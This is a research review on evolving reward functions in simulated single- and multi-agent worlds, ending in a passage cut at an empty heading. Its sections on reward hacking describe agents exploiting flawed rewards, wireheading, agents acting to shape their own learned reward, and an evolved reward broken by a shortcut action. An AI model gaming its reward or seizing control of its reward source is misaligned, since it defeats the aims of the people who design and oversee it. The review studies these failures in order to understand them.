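# Evolving reward functions in simulated multi-agent worlds, and how they can be hacked

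## What does it mean for a reward function to evolve?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, which might be a video game or a robot's workspace, and takes an action. The reward function then turns what happened into a number, the reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, and it learns by adjusting the policy to collect more reward over time. Research on where rewards come from often uses a simulated grid a few squares wide as the environment.

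Normally a person writes the reward function, and it stays fixed while the agent learns. Writing a good one is hard. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. According to *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), the alternatives also have problems, because human ratings are expensive and reward models trained on those ratings break down when an agent optimises against the models too hard.

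Nature does not define a reward function for an organism, as Belikov (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, so evolution must have produced whatever preferences the organism has. Some researchers copy this process by using repeated variation and selection to produce a reward function, which is then called an evolved reward function.

A system that evolves reward functions runs two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, agents learn from a reward function, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The slower outer loop compares how agents with different reward functions fared, keeps the reward functions that did well, and varies them. Doing well is defined by a fitness measure, which can be a score that a designer sets or simply survival and reproduction inside the simulation. The fitness measure may capture only part of the designer's aim, meaning what the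 people running the system want.

### The optimal reward framework

The standard formal account of the two loops comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. A longer article followed, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, and it defines the best reward function for an agent as

$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \{ F(h) \}$$

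- $A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm and settings.
- $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions the agent could use, and $r_A$ is one of them. In practice a few numbers, the reward parameters, specify each one.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of environments, $P$ is a probability distribution over that set, and $E$ is one environment drawn from it.
- $h$ is a history: everything the agent observes and does over its lifetime in $E$ while it learns from $r_A$. Chance plays a part, so $\langle A(r_A), E \rangle$ stands for the whole distribution of possible histories.
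- $F$ is the fitness function, which gives each history a single number.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, or average, and $\arg\max$ picks out the reward function with the highest average. That reward function is $r_A^{*}$.

A search program tests each candidate reward function over many agent lifetimes. In each lifetime, it draws an environment, lets a new agent learn there using that reward function, and scores the result. It then averages the scores and moves on to the next candidate.

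The fitness function scores the agent's entire lifetime, including the early period before it has learned to act well, so a reward function that speeds up learning has an advantage over one that leads to the same policy later. Because the set $\mathcal{R}_A$ also contains the fitness-based reward function, which rewards the agent directly for whatever $F$ counts, the optimal reward function can never have lower expected fitness than the fitness-based one. This guarantee holds only for environments drawn from $P$, and the equation has no term for the designer's aim.

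### Why the best reward can differ from the fitness measure

Singh and his co-authors tested the idea in small simulations. Their hungry-thirsty world is a grid of 6 by 6 squares, with walls that divide it into four rooms. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary between environments but not within a lifetime. An agent that eats is free of hunger for one time step, and each such step adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at every step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each reward function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one had these values:

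| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The fitness measure does not include water, but the best reward function takes away an extra 0.04 per step when a hungry agent is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a similar thirst penalty, and performance peaked at 0.04. Some reward functions made freedom from thirst so rewarding that agents did not eat often enough.

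The explanation lies in how the agent learns. It uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $b$ ranges over the actions available there. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later reward count for less. A meal first changes the estimates for squares near the food, and affects those for squares near the water only after many visits. With a thirst penalty, the agent learns to drink before meals affect those estimates.

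The boxes world is a starker example. Two boxes stand in corners of the grid, and a closed box contains food. When the agent opens a box, it must eat on the next step or the food escapes. In one version, the lifetime lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so no behaviour can raise fitness until then. Of the 54,000 reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried, the best one for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and were ready when the food came. Agents with the best fitness-based reward could only start learning at step 10,000. They also tended to stay beside one box, whereas agents with the best reward moved back and forth between the two, which yields more food in most of the environments.

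A third experiment used a bird that hunts worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. The bird cannot see a worm until it stands on the same square, and after each meal a new worm appears at the end of one of the other corridors. When the reward was based on fitness alone, the bird ate an average of 1.086 worms in 10,000 steps, because it planned from a faulty model of where worms would be and got stuck. A bird that moved at random, without learning, ate 60.51. The bird ate 408.70 with the best reward function, which put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the bird had not done recently.

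These worlds were small, and their designers built them to show the effect. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) claim more generally that a separate reward makes up for the limits of the learner. They let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. At a depth of eight or more, the bird could plan all the way to any worm, and no other reward function improved on the fitness-based one. At depth zero it could not plan at all, and again the reward made no difference. A separate reward helped only at depths in between. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need one. They also tested a task that other researchers had devised, in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. An extra reward for height helped at all but the coarsest setting of the learner.

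If the best reward compensates for a particular learner's weaknesses, it should change when the learner changes. Booth and colleagues found that it does when they ranked 5,196 reward functions in a modified hungry-thirsty world under different discount factors and learning rates. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One reward function kept agents fed for roughly 5,000 to 20,000 steps of training at a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. In a smaller comparison of 107 reward functions, two newer learning algorithms did best with the plain task score as their reward. That fits the conjecture that the best reward compensates for a learner's limits, though the 107 came from people's attempts at the task, not a systematic search. So there is little reason to expect a reward function evolved for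 one kind of agent in one range of worlds to suit another.

### Three arrangements

People use "evolving rewards" for systems that differ in who or what does the changing.

In the experiments above, a program searches over reward functions and ranks them by a score that a designer chose. This is evolution only in a loose sense, since nothing is born or dies. Singh and his co-authors tried every candidate on a list, and *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) follows the same method with 312,130 reward functions in each of two environments. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) instead improved a single reward function step by step, calculating which small changes would raise fitness. Within minutes, their method came close to matching the exhaustive search on the hungry-thirsty task. Other programs are closer to breeding. Bolouri and colleagues built one that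 keeps a population of reward functions, each with a policy that learned from it. A reward function survives only if its own policy scores higher on it than every other policy in the population does, and higher than random behaviour. A language model then writes variations on the survivors. The selection uses no task score, though a designer still wrote the selection rule.

A simulated population can also evolve reward functions without a score. Each agent inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, learns from it during its life, and has offspring if it lives long enough and finds enough food. Reward functions spread when the agents that carry them leave more descendants. Fitness is then survival and reproduction, and the designer can influence evolution only through the rules of the world, such as how much food there is, what kills an agent, and what resources a birth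 uses up.

In the remaining arrangement, the reward changes within one agent's life rather than across generations. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), a procedure inside the agent adjusts the reward as the agent gains experience, still to serve the designer's objective. Problems arise when the agent's own actions influence which reward function it ends up with. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) proves that such an agent, if it tries to maximise the value of the reward function it will eventually learn, can choose actions that are certain to be worse by every reward function it might have learned. The extreme case is wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the source of its own reward.

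### Reward hacking and simulated worlds

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a reward or fitness measure in a way that fails the aim behind it. For example, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function that would keep the agent in the hungry-thirsty world fed. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it 1.0, gave −1.0 to being both, which was worst, and gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step and never risks getting thirsty on the walk back from the food. Of the participants, 53% submitted reward functions that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

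An outer loop can weed out a reward function like that one, because an agent that only drinks has a fitness of zero. But selection acts only on behavior that occurs in the simulation. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched over twelve numbers that define an agent's drives: how strongly it responds to seeing something new, to picking up or dropping an object, and to opening a door or box, and how quickly each need is relieved and returns. The winning reward function helped agents learn both tasks used in the search. He then retrained agents on one of those tasks with an action absent from the search, a free reset that satisfied every need at once. Average success over training was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it, lower than for agents with no evolved reward. Metoyer ran this small experiment alone, but he publicly registered his prediction before he had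 any results.

Metoyer's agents, like those of Singh and Booth, were each alone in their environment. A multi-agent simulation puts many agents in one world, where they may compete for food, help or harm one another, and in some cases reproduce. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes one with births and deaths, in which each agent carries a genotype and receives reward for the survival of genotypes similar to its own. The researchers wrote those rewards by hand. When the rewards also evolve, the optimal reward framework applies less well, because each agent's environment includes the other agents. The distribution $P$ shifts as their reward functions change, so a reward function that does well among the current agents may do badly among their descendants.

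Any attempt to evolve rewards in such a world therefore raises two questions. The first is how the system can be hacked, either by an agent that exploits its reward or by a reward function that scores well on the fitness measure but fails to achieve the designer's aim. The second is what the system can't learn because the simulation leaves out people, opportunities and shortcuts that exist in the real world.

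## How do simulated populations evolve rewards, and which rewards result?

Researchers have tried to evolve rewards in simulated populations since the early 1990s. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) gave each agent two neural networks, programs that turn inputs into outputs through layers of adjustable weights. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) explains that an evaluation network produced the agent's reward, using inherited weights that stayed fixed for life. An action network, also inherited, chose what the agent did and could change through learning. Mutations made rewards vary between agents, so evolution could select among them.

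This design is attractive because evolution gets very little information from each life, in nature only the number of offspring. An agent's senses supply far more, but they show only indirectly how well the agent is doing. *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution may connect these two sources of information by turning sensory information into reinforcement signals. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, add that an animal's inner evaluation of its actions must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

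Later experiments used more capable learners. In some, a game score determined which reward functions survived, and in others, birth and starvation did.

### Selection by game results

Muszyński and colleagues searched a very small set of reward functions in the video game Pong, where two players bat a ball back and forth and score when it passes the other's paddle. Their agent controls the right-hand paddle and learns from the pixels on the screen. Its reward depends only on which of three regions the ball is in: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, or behind the agent's own. Each region gives a reward of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible reward functions. For example, the code 100 means a reward of 1 when the ball is behind the opponent's paddle and 0 elsewhere.

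The search used three fitness measures: points won, points lost, and "cooperation", which is how long play lasts before either side loses the point. It began with three reward functions and trained a separate agent on each. After every further million steps of training, the program tested the agents for 100,000 steps. It then dropped the worst reward function for each measure and added new ones, until it had tried all eight and one was left per measure. The remaining reward functions were 100 for points won, 000 for points lost, and 110 for cooperation.

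The result for losing makes sense because counting lost points doesn't distinguish an agent that learned to lose from one that never learned to play. A reward of 000 gives the agent nothing whatever happens, so it learned nothing useful and lost about 1,340 points per test. Three other reward functions did about as well at losing, with averages between 1,321 and 1,366.

The reward function that won for cooperation, 110, also rewards the agent for scoring, which Muszyński and colleagues doubt a designer would have thought of. Its lead over 010, which rewards the agent only while the ball is between the paddles, was small. When the team trained agents on all eight reward functions without eliminating any and tested them eight times, a point lasted 187.34 steps on average under 110 and 187.29 under 010. At 8 million steps 110 was well ahead, by 253 to 181, but at 9 million it was slightly behind,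 by 223 to 229, so which of the two evolved depended on when the search stopped.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, worked on a much larger scale. Their 30 agents played capture the flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A win or loss at the end of thousands of actions is too rare a signal to learn from. So each agent also had an internal reward function, with a weight for each of 13 game events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The inner learning and outer selection have separate objectives:

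$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid \mathbf{w}_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\right] \qquad J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}_p, \phi_p \mid \boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{P}(\text{the team of } \pi_p \text{ wins})$$

Here $\pi_p$ is the policy of agent $p$, $\rho_{p,t}$ is the game points it receives at step $t$, and $\mathbf{w}_p$ turns those points into internal reward. $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\phi_p$ is the agent's other settings, such as the learning rate, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the whole population. Both quantities are averages over random maps and over teammates and opponents of similar skill. During training, the program replaced agents that did badly with mutated versions of better ones, so reward weights spread when they helped agents win games.

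The reward weights changed over 450,000 games. Early on, agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when opponents captured the flag both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often towards the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans with experience of such games. Two professional games testers practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents and still won only 25% of games. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, and agents with a hand-tuned reward levelled off below strong human players. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the agents' skill to a combination of methods, which also included an external memory and a network that works on two time scales, so the evolved reward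 explains only part of the gain. The agents also reacted faster than people, in 258 milliseconds compared with 559, but they still won more often when the researchers cut their tagging accuracy to roughly human levels.

### Selection by hunger and birth

Kanagawa and Doya (2024) dropped the score in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*. Their world is a walled square with simple physics, which starts with 50 round agents and holds up to 100 items of food. Each agent has a motor on each side of its body, sensors that cover the area in front of it, and a mouth at the front, and it eats food by touching it. New food appears at random places, at most one item every 50 steps.

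Each agent learns from a reward function with two terms:

$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

- $n_t$ is the number of food items the agent eats at step $t$.
- $|a_t|$ is the size of its motor output, the square root of the sum of the two squared motor forces.
- $w_{\text{food}}$ and $w_{\text{act}}$ are the weights that evolve. They stay fixed during an agent's life.

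The agent also has an energy level $e$, which does not enter the reward. Each item of food adds 1 to it. Every step takes away 0.001, plus 0.00002 times $|a_t|$ for movement. The chance of dying in any step, $h$, depends on energy and age $t$, and the chance of having a child, $b$, depends on energy:

$$h = \frac{c_1}{1+c_2 \exp(c_3 e)} + c_4 \exp(c_5 t) \qquad b = \frac{c_6}{1+\exp(-c_7 e)}$$

The numbers $c_1$ to $c_7$ are positive constants. The first part of $h$ shrinks as energy rises, so hungry agents die sooner, and the second part grows with age. Births become more likely with energy, up to a ceiling $c_6$ of 0.0004 per step. (The printed formula for $b$ lacks the minus sign, but the text makes clear that well-fed agents have more children.)

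A child has one parent and receives 40% of that parent's energy. It also inherits both reward weights, each with a random change. Most changes are tiny and a few are very large, but every weight stays between −10 and 10. The child inherits nothing that its parent learned. Its policy starts as a random neural network, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates every 1,024 steps.

Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. All weights started near zero. The food weight became positive in all five runs and mostly exceeded 4. The movement weight became largely positive in two runs and slightly negative in three. With mutation but no selection, the weights instead spread into all four corners of the permitted range.

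A slightly negative movement weight makes sense, because moving uses energy. The positive weights surprised Kanagawa and Doya, who guess that a positive weight gets newborn agents moving before they have ever eaten. The agents' short lifetimes fit that guess. The average agent lived 6,310 steps, enough for only about six policy updates, so many died before they could have learned much.

When the movement weight is positive, the reward for moving can easily exceed the reward for eating. The force of each motor lies between −20 and 80, so $|a_t|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{80^2+80^2}$, or about 113. According to the reward equation, a step at full force then gives 0.01 × 113 × $w_{\text{act}}$, or about 1.13 $w_{\text{act}}$, while an item of food gives $w_{\text{food}}$ once. If the two weights are equal, one step at full force gives slightly more reward than an item of food. The average agent ate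 about one item per 1,000 steps, and in that time it could collect up to 1,130 $w_{\text{act}}$ by moving. Steering towards food also reduces the movement reward. An agent that turns by resting one motor gets 0.80 $w_{\text{act}}$ for the step instead of 1.13 $w_{\text{act}}$, so with equal weights it loses about as much reward in three such steps as it gains from an item of food.

These figures assume that the program used the equation as printed. In a later paper, Kanagawa and Doya divide the movement term by its maximum, so a step at full force gives a reward of only 0.01 $w_{\text{act}}$. If the 2024 program did the same, 1,000 steps at full force would give 10 $w_{\text{act}}$, which at equal weights is still ten times the reward from food. Either way, the agents in two of the five runs had a strong incentive to move, which drains their energy. Their lineages survived anyway, presumably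 because an agent that keeps moving runs into food.

Kanagawa and Doya then changed how much food there was per unit of area, and where it appeared.

| World | Average lifetime (steps) | Food eaten per step | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | 0.001 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Largely positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Smaller area, denser food | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear direction |
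| Larger area, sparser food | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Positive | Positive or negative, a little lower than in the baseline |
| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Almost no evolution | Almost no evolution |
| Food cluster that moves | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Similar to the baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

When food was plentiful, agents survived whatever their reward function, and the weights barely evolved. The most informative case is the food cluster that moved clockwise to the next corner each time the agents had eaten 1,000 items. Positive movement weights disappeared there, although lifetimes and food intake were close to the baseline, so a harsher world cannot explain the change. Kanagawa and Doya argue that random movement finds enough food when food is spread evenly, whereas a moving cluster makes learning more important and favours rewards that save energy.

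Populations often died out when energy consumption was set higher. In sets of ten shorter runs, raising the energy consumed by movement from 0.00002 to 0.00003 wiped out half of the populations, and raising it to 0.00004 wiped out all of them. Raising basic energy consumption from 0.001 to 0.0015 wiped out 30% of populations, and doubling it wiped out 90%. Rewards thus evolved in a fairly narrow range between abundance and extinction, and the researchers chose the energy settings to keep the population in that range.

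Two more experiments added a second type of food. Poor food gave 0.2 energy instead of 1. Its weight ranged from mainly negative to positive across runs, although eating it always helped a little. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a negative weight may have kept agents free to look for better food. Poisonous food took away 0.4 or 0.6 energy (the paper gives both figures), yet its weight was positive in most runs. The world held up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones, so an agent that ate everything in that proportion would still gain at least 2.4 energy for every four items. A wrong weight on poison does such an agent little harm, so selection acts on that weight only weakly. The weight for normal food was large and positive throughout.

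### Predators, prey and pitfalls

Other agents matter in that world mainly as competitors for food. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators, with room for 450 prey and 50 predators. Only prey can eat the food, and a predator that catches one gains 60% of its energy. Both kinds of agent evolve the weights of the same reward function:

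$$r_t = w_{\text{eat}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, \frac{|f_t|}{F} + 0.1\, w_{\text{prey}}\, s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\, w_{\text{pred}}\, s_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $n_t$ counts food items or captured prey, $|f_t|$ is the motor output, and $F$ is its maximum. The terms $s_{\text{prey}}$ and $s_{\text{pred}}$ run from 0, when no such agent is in view, to 1 on contact. A negative $w_{\text{pred}}$ in prey works like fear. A positive $w_{\text{prey}}$ in prey rewards them for being near their own kind, whether or not they help each other.

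Over roughly 500 generations of prey, the food weight became clearly positive in both species. Prey always evolved a positive weight on movement, while the predators' weight could be positive or negative. In most of the five runs, prey also evolved a positive weight on seeing other prey. Fear of predators evolved less consistently. In two runs, most prey evolved a positive weight on seeing predators, along with a strong reward for seeing other prey.

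In one run, two different reward functions persisted side by side after the prey split into two family lines about halfway through. One line had mostly positive weights on predators and formed larger groups. The other had negative weights on both predators and prey, stayed more isolated, and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The solitary line overtook the other between 8 and 9 million steps. Other runs also contained some prey with positive weights on predators and some with negative weights, so the average weight in a population can hide two strategies.

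The surroundings changed these results in ways that are hard to predict. When predators had wider mouths, which made prey easier to catch, more fear and more reward for company evolved. A richer food supply increased the number of predators and reduced the number of prey, and most prey in that world had positive weights on predators. The food weight of the wide-mouthed predators became negative on average, and Kanagawa and Doya propose that less greedy predators avoid wiping out their own food supply. In one run that they excluded, highly food-motivated predators did go extinct after the number of prey collapsed. But preserving the food supply benefits the whole population, including its greedy members, so it does not by itself explain why restrained predators would leave more offspring than greedy ones. The exclusions also matter because frequent extinctions left Kanagawa and Doya with only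 5 of 13 runs for the richest food supply.

They also replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls, which took 10 units of energy from any agent that hit one. In all five runs that avoided extinction, agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pitfalls. Food had piled up around the pitfalls, and a well-fed agent could survive several collisions, so approaching them was often worth the risk. Selection favoured whatever led to offspring in that layout, where a pitfall was also a sign of food, even though a negative weight on pitfalls might seem the natural design.

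### Rewards that parents revise

In all these experiments, reward weights change at random, and selection determines which changes persist. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) uses a method called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), in which a parent's experience sets the direction of the change.

Bailey's world is a three-dimensional physics simulation with plants and, at the start, 100 round creatures called Ents. They eat plants, processed fruit and sometimes one another, and they carry and exchange objects. An Ent that is ready to give birth does so when another touches it. The initial maximum lifespan is 200 simulated seconds. At each step an Ent receives the reward

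$$R = f\,\theta_{\text{consumption}} + b\,\theta_{\text{reproduction}} + p\,\theta_{\text{pain}} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \Delta C_j\,\theta_j$$

where $f$ is the mass of food eaten, $b$ the number of offspring and $p$ the pain from injury or early death. $\Delta C_j$ is the change in the Ent's holdings of currency $j$. The fourth currency is coins, which have no use. The coefficients $\theta$ are the weights of the reward function.

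An Ent inherits its coefficients from its mother. It also inherits an expectation $E_i(\tau)$ for each component $i$, which is the amount of reward from that component that an Ent should have gathered by age $\tau$. When an Ent gives birth, the program compares the reward it has actually gathered, $A_i$, with this expectation, and the child receives

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \beta_i\,\text{sgn}(A_i - E_i(\tau)) \qquad E_i'(\tau) = E_i(\tau) + \alpha_i\,\text{sgn}(A_i - E_i(\tau))$$

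The function sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A mother therefore passes on a higher coin coefficient and a higher expectation if it gathered more reward from coins than expected, and lower ones if it gathered less. The step sizes $\beta_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are fixed. For coins, $\beta$ is 0.0114, so a coefficient of 0.3 takes about 26 consecutive downward steps to reach zero. The pain coefficient is always −1.

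Unlike Kanagawa and Doya's agents, which each learn their own policy, all Ents share one policy, and its inputs do not include an Ent's own coefficients. An Ent that inherits an unusual coefficient therefore acts on the same policy as its neighbours. Coefficients affect behaviour only through this shared policy, which adapts to the rewards of the whole population. Bailey compares this to a majority vote. Mothers that happened to collect fewer coins had more time to eat and mate, so they had more children and cast more votes for a lower coin coefficient.

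Before the main tests, Bailey trained a policy with a coin coefficient of 0.3, high enough that Ents kept collecting coins. With this policy fixed, populations were safe at up to 30 coins every ten seconds and always died out at 50 or more, because the Ents spent too much time on coins. The main challenge then steadily raised the supply from 10 coins every ten seconds to 107 after 10,000 seconds, or 150 in a faster version, and kept raising it after that. Further challenges turned the coins into "vitamins", which add energy and raise the chance of reproduction, or "poisons", which do the opposite.

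| Challenge | Populations that survived | Average final coin coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Rising coins, no reward updating (with or without learning and gene evolution) | 0 of 80 | Fixed at 0.3 |
| Rising coins, RULE, slower rise | 8 of 10 | 0.03 |
| Rising coins, RULE, faster rise | 10 of 12 | 0.04 |
| Rising coins, RULE and gene evolution, slower rise | 9 of 12 | 0.03 |
| Rising coins, RULE and gene evolution, faster rise | 0 of 12 | None survived |
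| Vitamins, weaker and stronger, RULE | 12 of 12 | 1.0 |
| Weaker poison, slower rise, RULE | 9 of 12 | 0.01 |
| Stronger poison, faster rise, RULE | 0 of 12 | None survived |

The comparison on coins is convincing because learning alone kept populations alive longer but never saved one, while changing the reward function did. The vitamin results are weaker evidence about survival, since vitamins help any Ent that picks them up and Bailey reports no runs without RULE. However, the coefficient did move in the right direction, and it rose faster for the stronger vitamins. The poison runs that failed combined a stronger dose with a faster rise, so we can't tell which of the two was fatal.

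In the last experiment, Ents had never encountered coins during training and began with a coin coefficient of 0.001. When Bailey introduced useless coins, the coefficient stayed near zero. When vitamins appeared instead, the coefficient started to rise after about 2,000 seconds and reached 1 at about 15,000. RULE can therefore strengthen a reward that was almost absent if the reward function already contains a term for it.

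Gene evolution also changed the Ents' bodies, including their size and lifespan. When the coin supply rose slowly, some populations evolved smaller, shorter-lived Ents. In the example Bailey shows, the population grew sharply after about 14,000 seconds and eventually collected nearly all the coins. When the supply rose quickly, every population collapsed, and the added genetic variation seems to have done more harm than good.

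RULE contains a feedback loop that could inflate the coefficients. $A_i$ measures reward, so a child with a higher coefficient receives more reward for the same behaviour. It is then more likely to beat the expectation and pass on an even higher coefficient. Each success also raises the expectation for the descendants, which counteracts the loop, but this is enough only if $\beta$ is small. Bailey found that above a certain step size, the coefficients always ended up at their upper or lower limits.

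Those limits are built into the program, which caps every coefficient at 1 and keeps those for eating and reproduction from falling below 0. The fixed pain coefficient also gives the others a scale. If it could grow too, all the coefficients could in principle grow together without changing which behaviour brings the most reward. Bailey adds that the need to survive may limit inflation, because an Ent that gets more and more reward for one activity may neglect others it needs. When the coin supply was constant, the coefficients showed no systematic rise, even with RULE and gene evolution both active. With vitamins, however, the coin coefficient rose to exactly 1 in all twelve runs. Collecting them helped the Ents survive and reproduce, so the need to survive did not restrain the coefficient, which stopped at the program's limit.

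### Small worlds, few terms, built-in fitness

These experiments all simulated small populations: 30 agents playing capture the flag, at most 200 in Kanagawa and Doya's first world and 500 in their second, and 100 at the start of Bailey's runs. By contrast, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated more than 60,000 agents on a grid of over a million squares. Those agents have no reward function and do not learn, and each inherits a mutated copy of its parent's policy. Some behaviours appeared only in large enough worlds, and long trips inland to gather resources emerged less reliably in small ones. World size could also affect which rewards evolve, but none of the reward experiments comes close to that scale.

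The reward functions are also short. They have two to four evolving weights in Kanagawa and Doya's main experiments, seven coefficients (one of them fixed) in Bailey's, and thirteen event weights in capture the flag. In each case the researchers chose what the reward could depend on, and evolution only set the numbers. Bailey's Ents could come to value vitamins because the reward already had a term for coins. Bailey discusses letting a population add terms when it meets something surprising, but did not implement this.

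When a simulation selects for survival instead of a score, the designer's rules, including any mistakes in them, still define fitness. In an early version of Bailey's simulation, a sign error gave Ents energy for moving backwards, and they soon learned to race backwards in tight circles instead of eating.

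## When do rewards for helping others evolve?

Kanagawa and Doya's prey evolved a reward for seeing other prey, but they could not make sacrifices to help each other. A reward for such sacrifices is harder to evolve because it has to persist in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. In the simplest example, the prisoner's dilemma, two agents meet and each can give up $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$. Both do better if both help than if neither does, but each keeps $c$ by refusing, whatever the other does.

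Suppose some agents have a reward function that teaches them to help, and the others have a selfish one. If agents meet at random, both kinds have the same chance $x$ of meeting a helper. Helpers then get $xb - c$ on average and selfish agents get $xb$. Helpers get $c$ less however common they are, so they leave fewer offspring and the altruistic reward dies out. This happens even though a population of only helpers would do better than a selfish one, because selection acts on differences between individuals within the same population.

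### Hamilton's rule

The outcome can change if helpers meet helpers more often than selfish agents do. Let $r$ (which here has nothing to do with reward) be the difference between the two probabilities:

$$r = P(\text{partner helps} \mid \text{helper}) - P(\text{partner helps} \mid \text{selfish})$$

Helpers then get $rb - c$ more than selfish agents on average, so helping spreads if

$$rb > c$$

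This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 to explain altruism between relatives. For relatives, $r$ is relatedness, which *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines as the probability that a gene variant drawn from the helper is identical by descent to the one at the same position in the recipient. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

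For example, suppose helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more, a fifth of the population help, and $r$ is 1/2. A helper then meets another helper 60% of the time, and a selfish agent meets one 10% of the time. Helpers average 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 extra offspring, and selfish agents average 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The difference of 0.5 equals ½ × 3 − 1, as the rule predicts. If $r$ were 1/8, helpers would average 0.625 fewer offspring than selfish agents.

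According to *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025), researchers agree that the classical version of the rule works when the effects of helping on fitness are linear and independent, and other cases need more general versions. The classical version is therefore only a rough guide to games in which a shared resource collapses if it falls below some threshold.

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, give a similar result for preferences, which play the part of reward functions in their theory. Pairs of agents play a game without knowing each other's preferences, and material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Under some technical conditions, the preference that resists invasion by others is

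$$u(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

where $\pi(x,y)$ is the payoff from playing $x$ against $y$. The second term is what the agent would get if its partner acted as it does, and $\kappa$ is the weight on that moral consideration. Alger and Weibull prove that the stable $\kappa$ equals $r$, measured when one of the two types is very rare. With random matching, $\kappa$ is zero and pure selfishness wins. In the helping game above, an agent with this preference helps exactly when $\kappa b > c$, which is Hamilton's rule again.

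Whether agents can see each other's preferences also matters. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) summarises earlier work by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya on randomly matched agents. When preferences are fully visible, only outcomes that maximise the joint payoff can survive, because agents can treat selfish partners differently. Self-interested behaviour evolves instead when preferences are hidden.

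### Evolving a reward for cooperation

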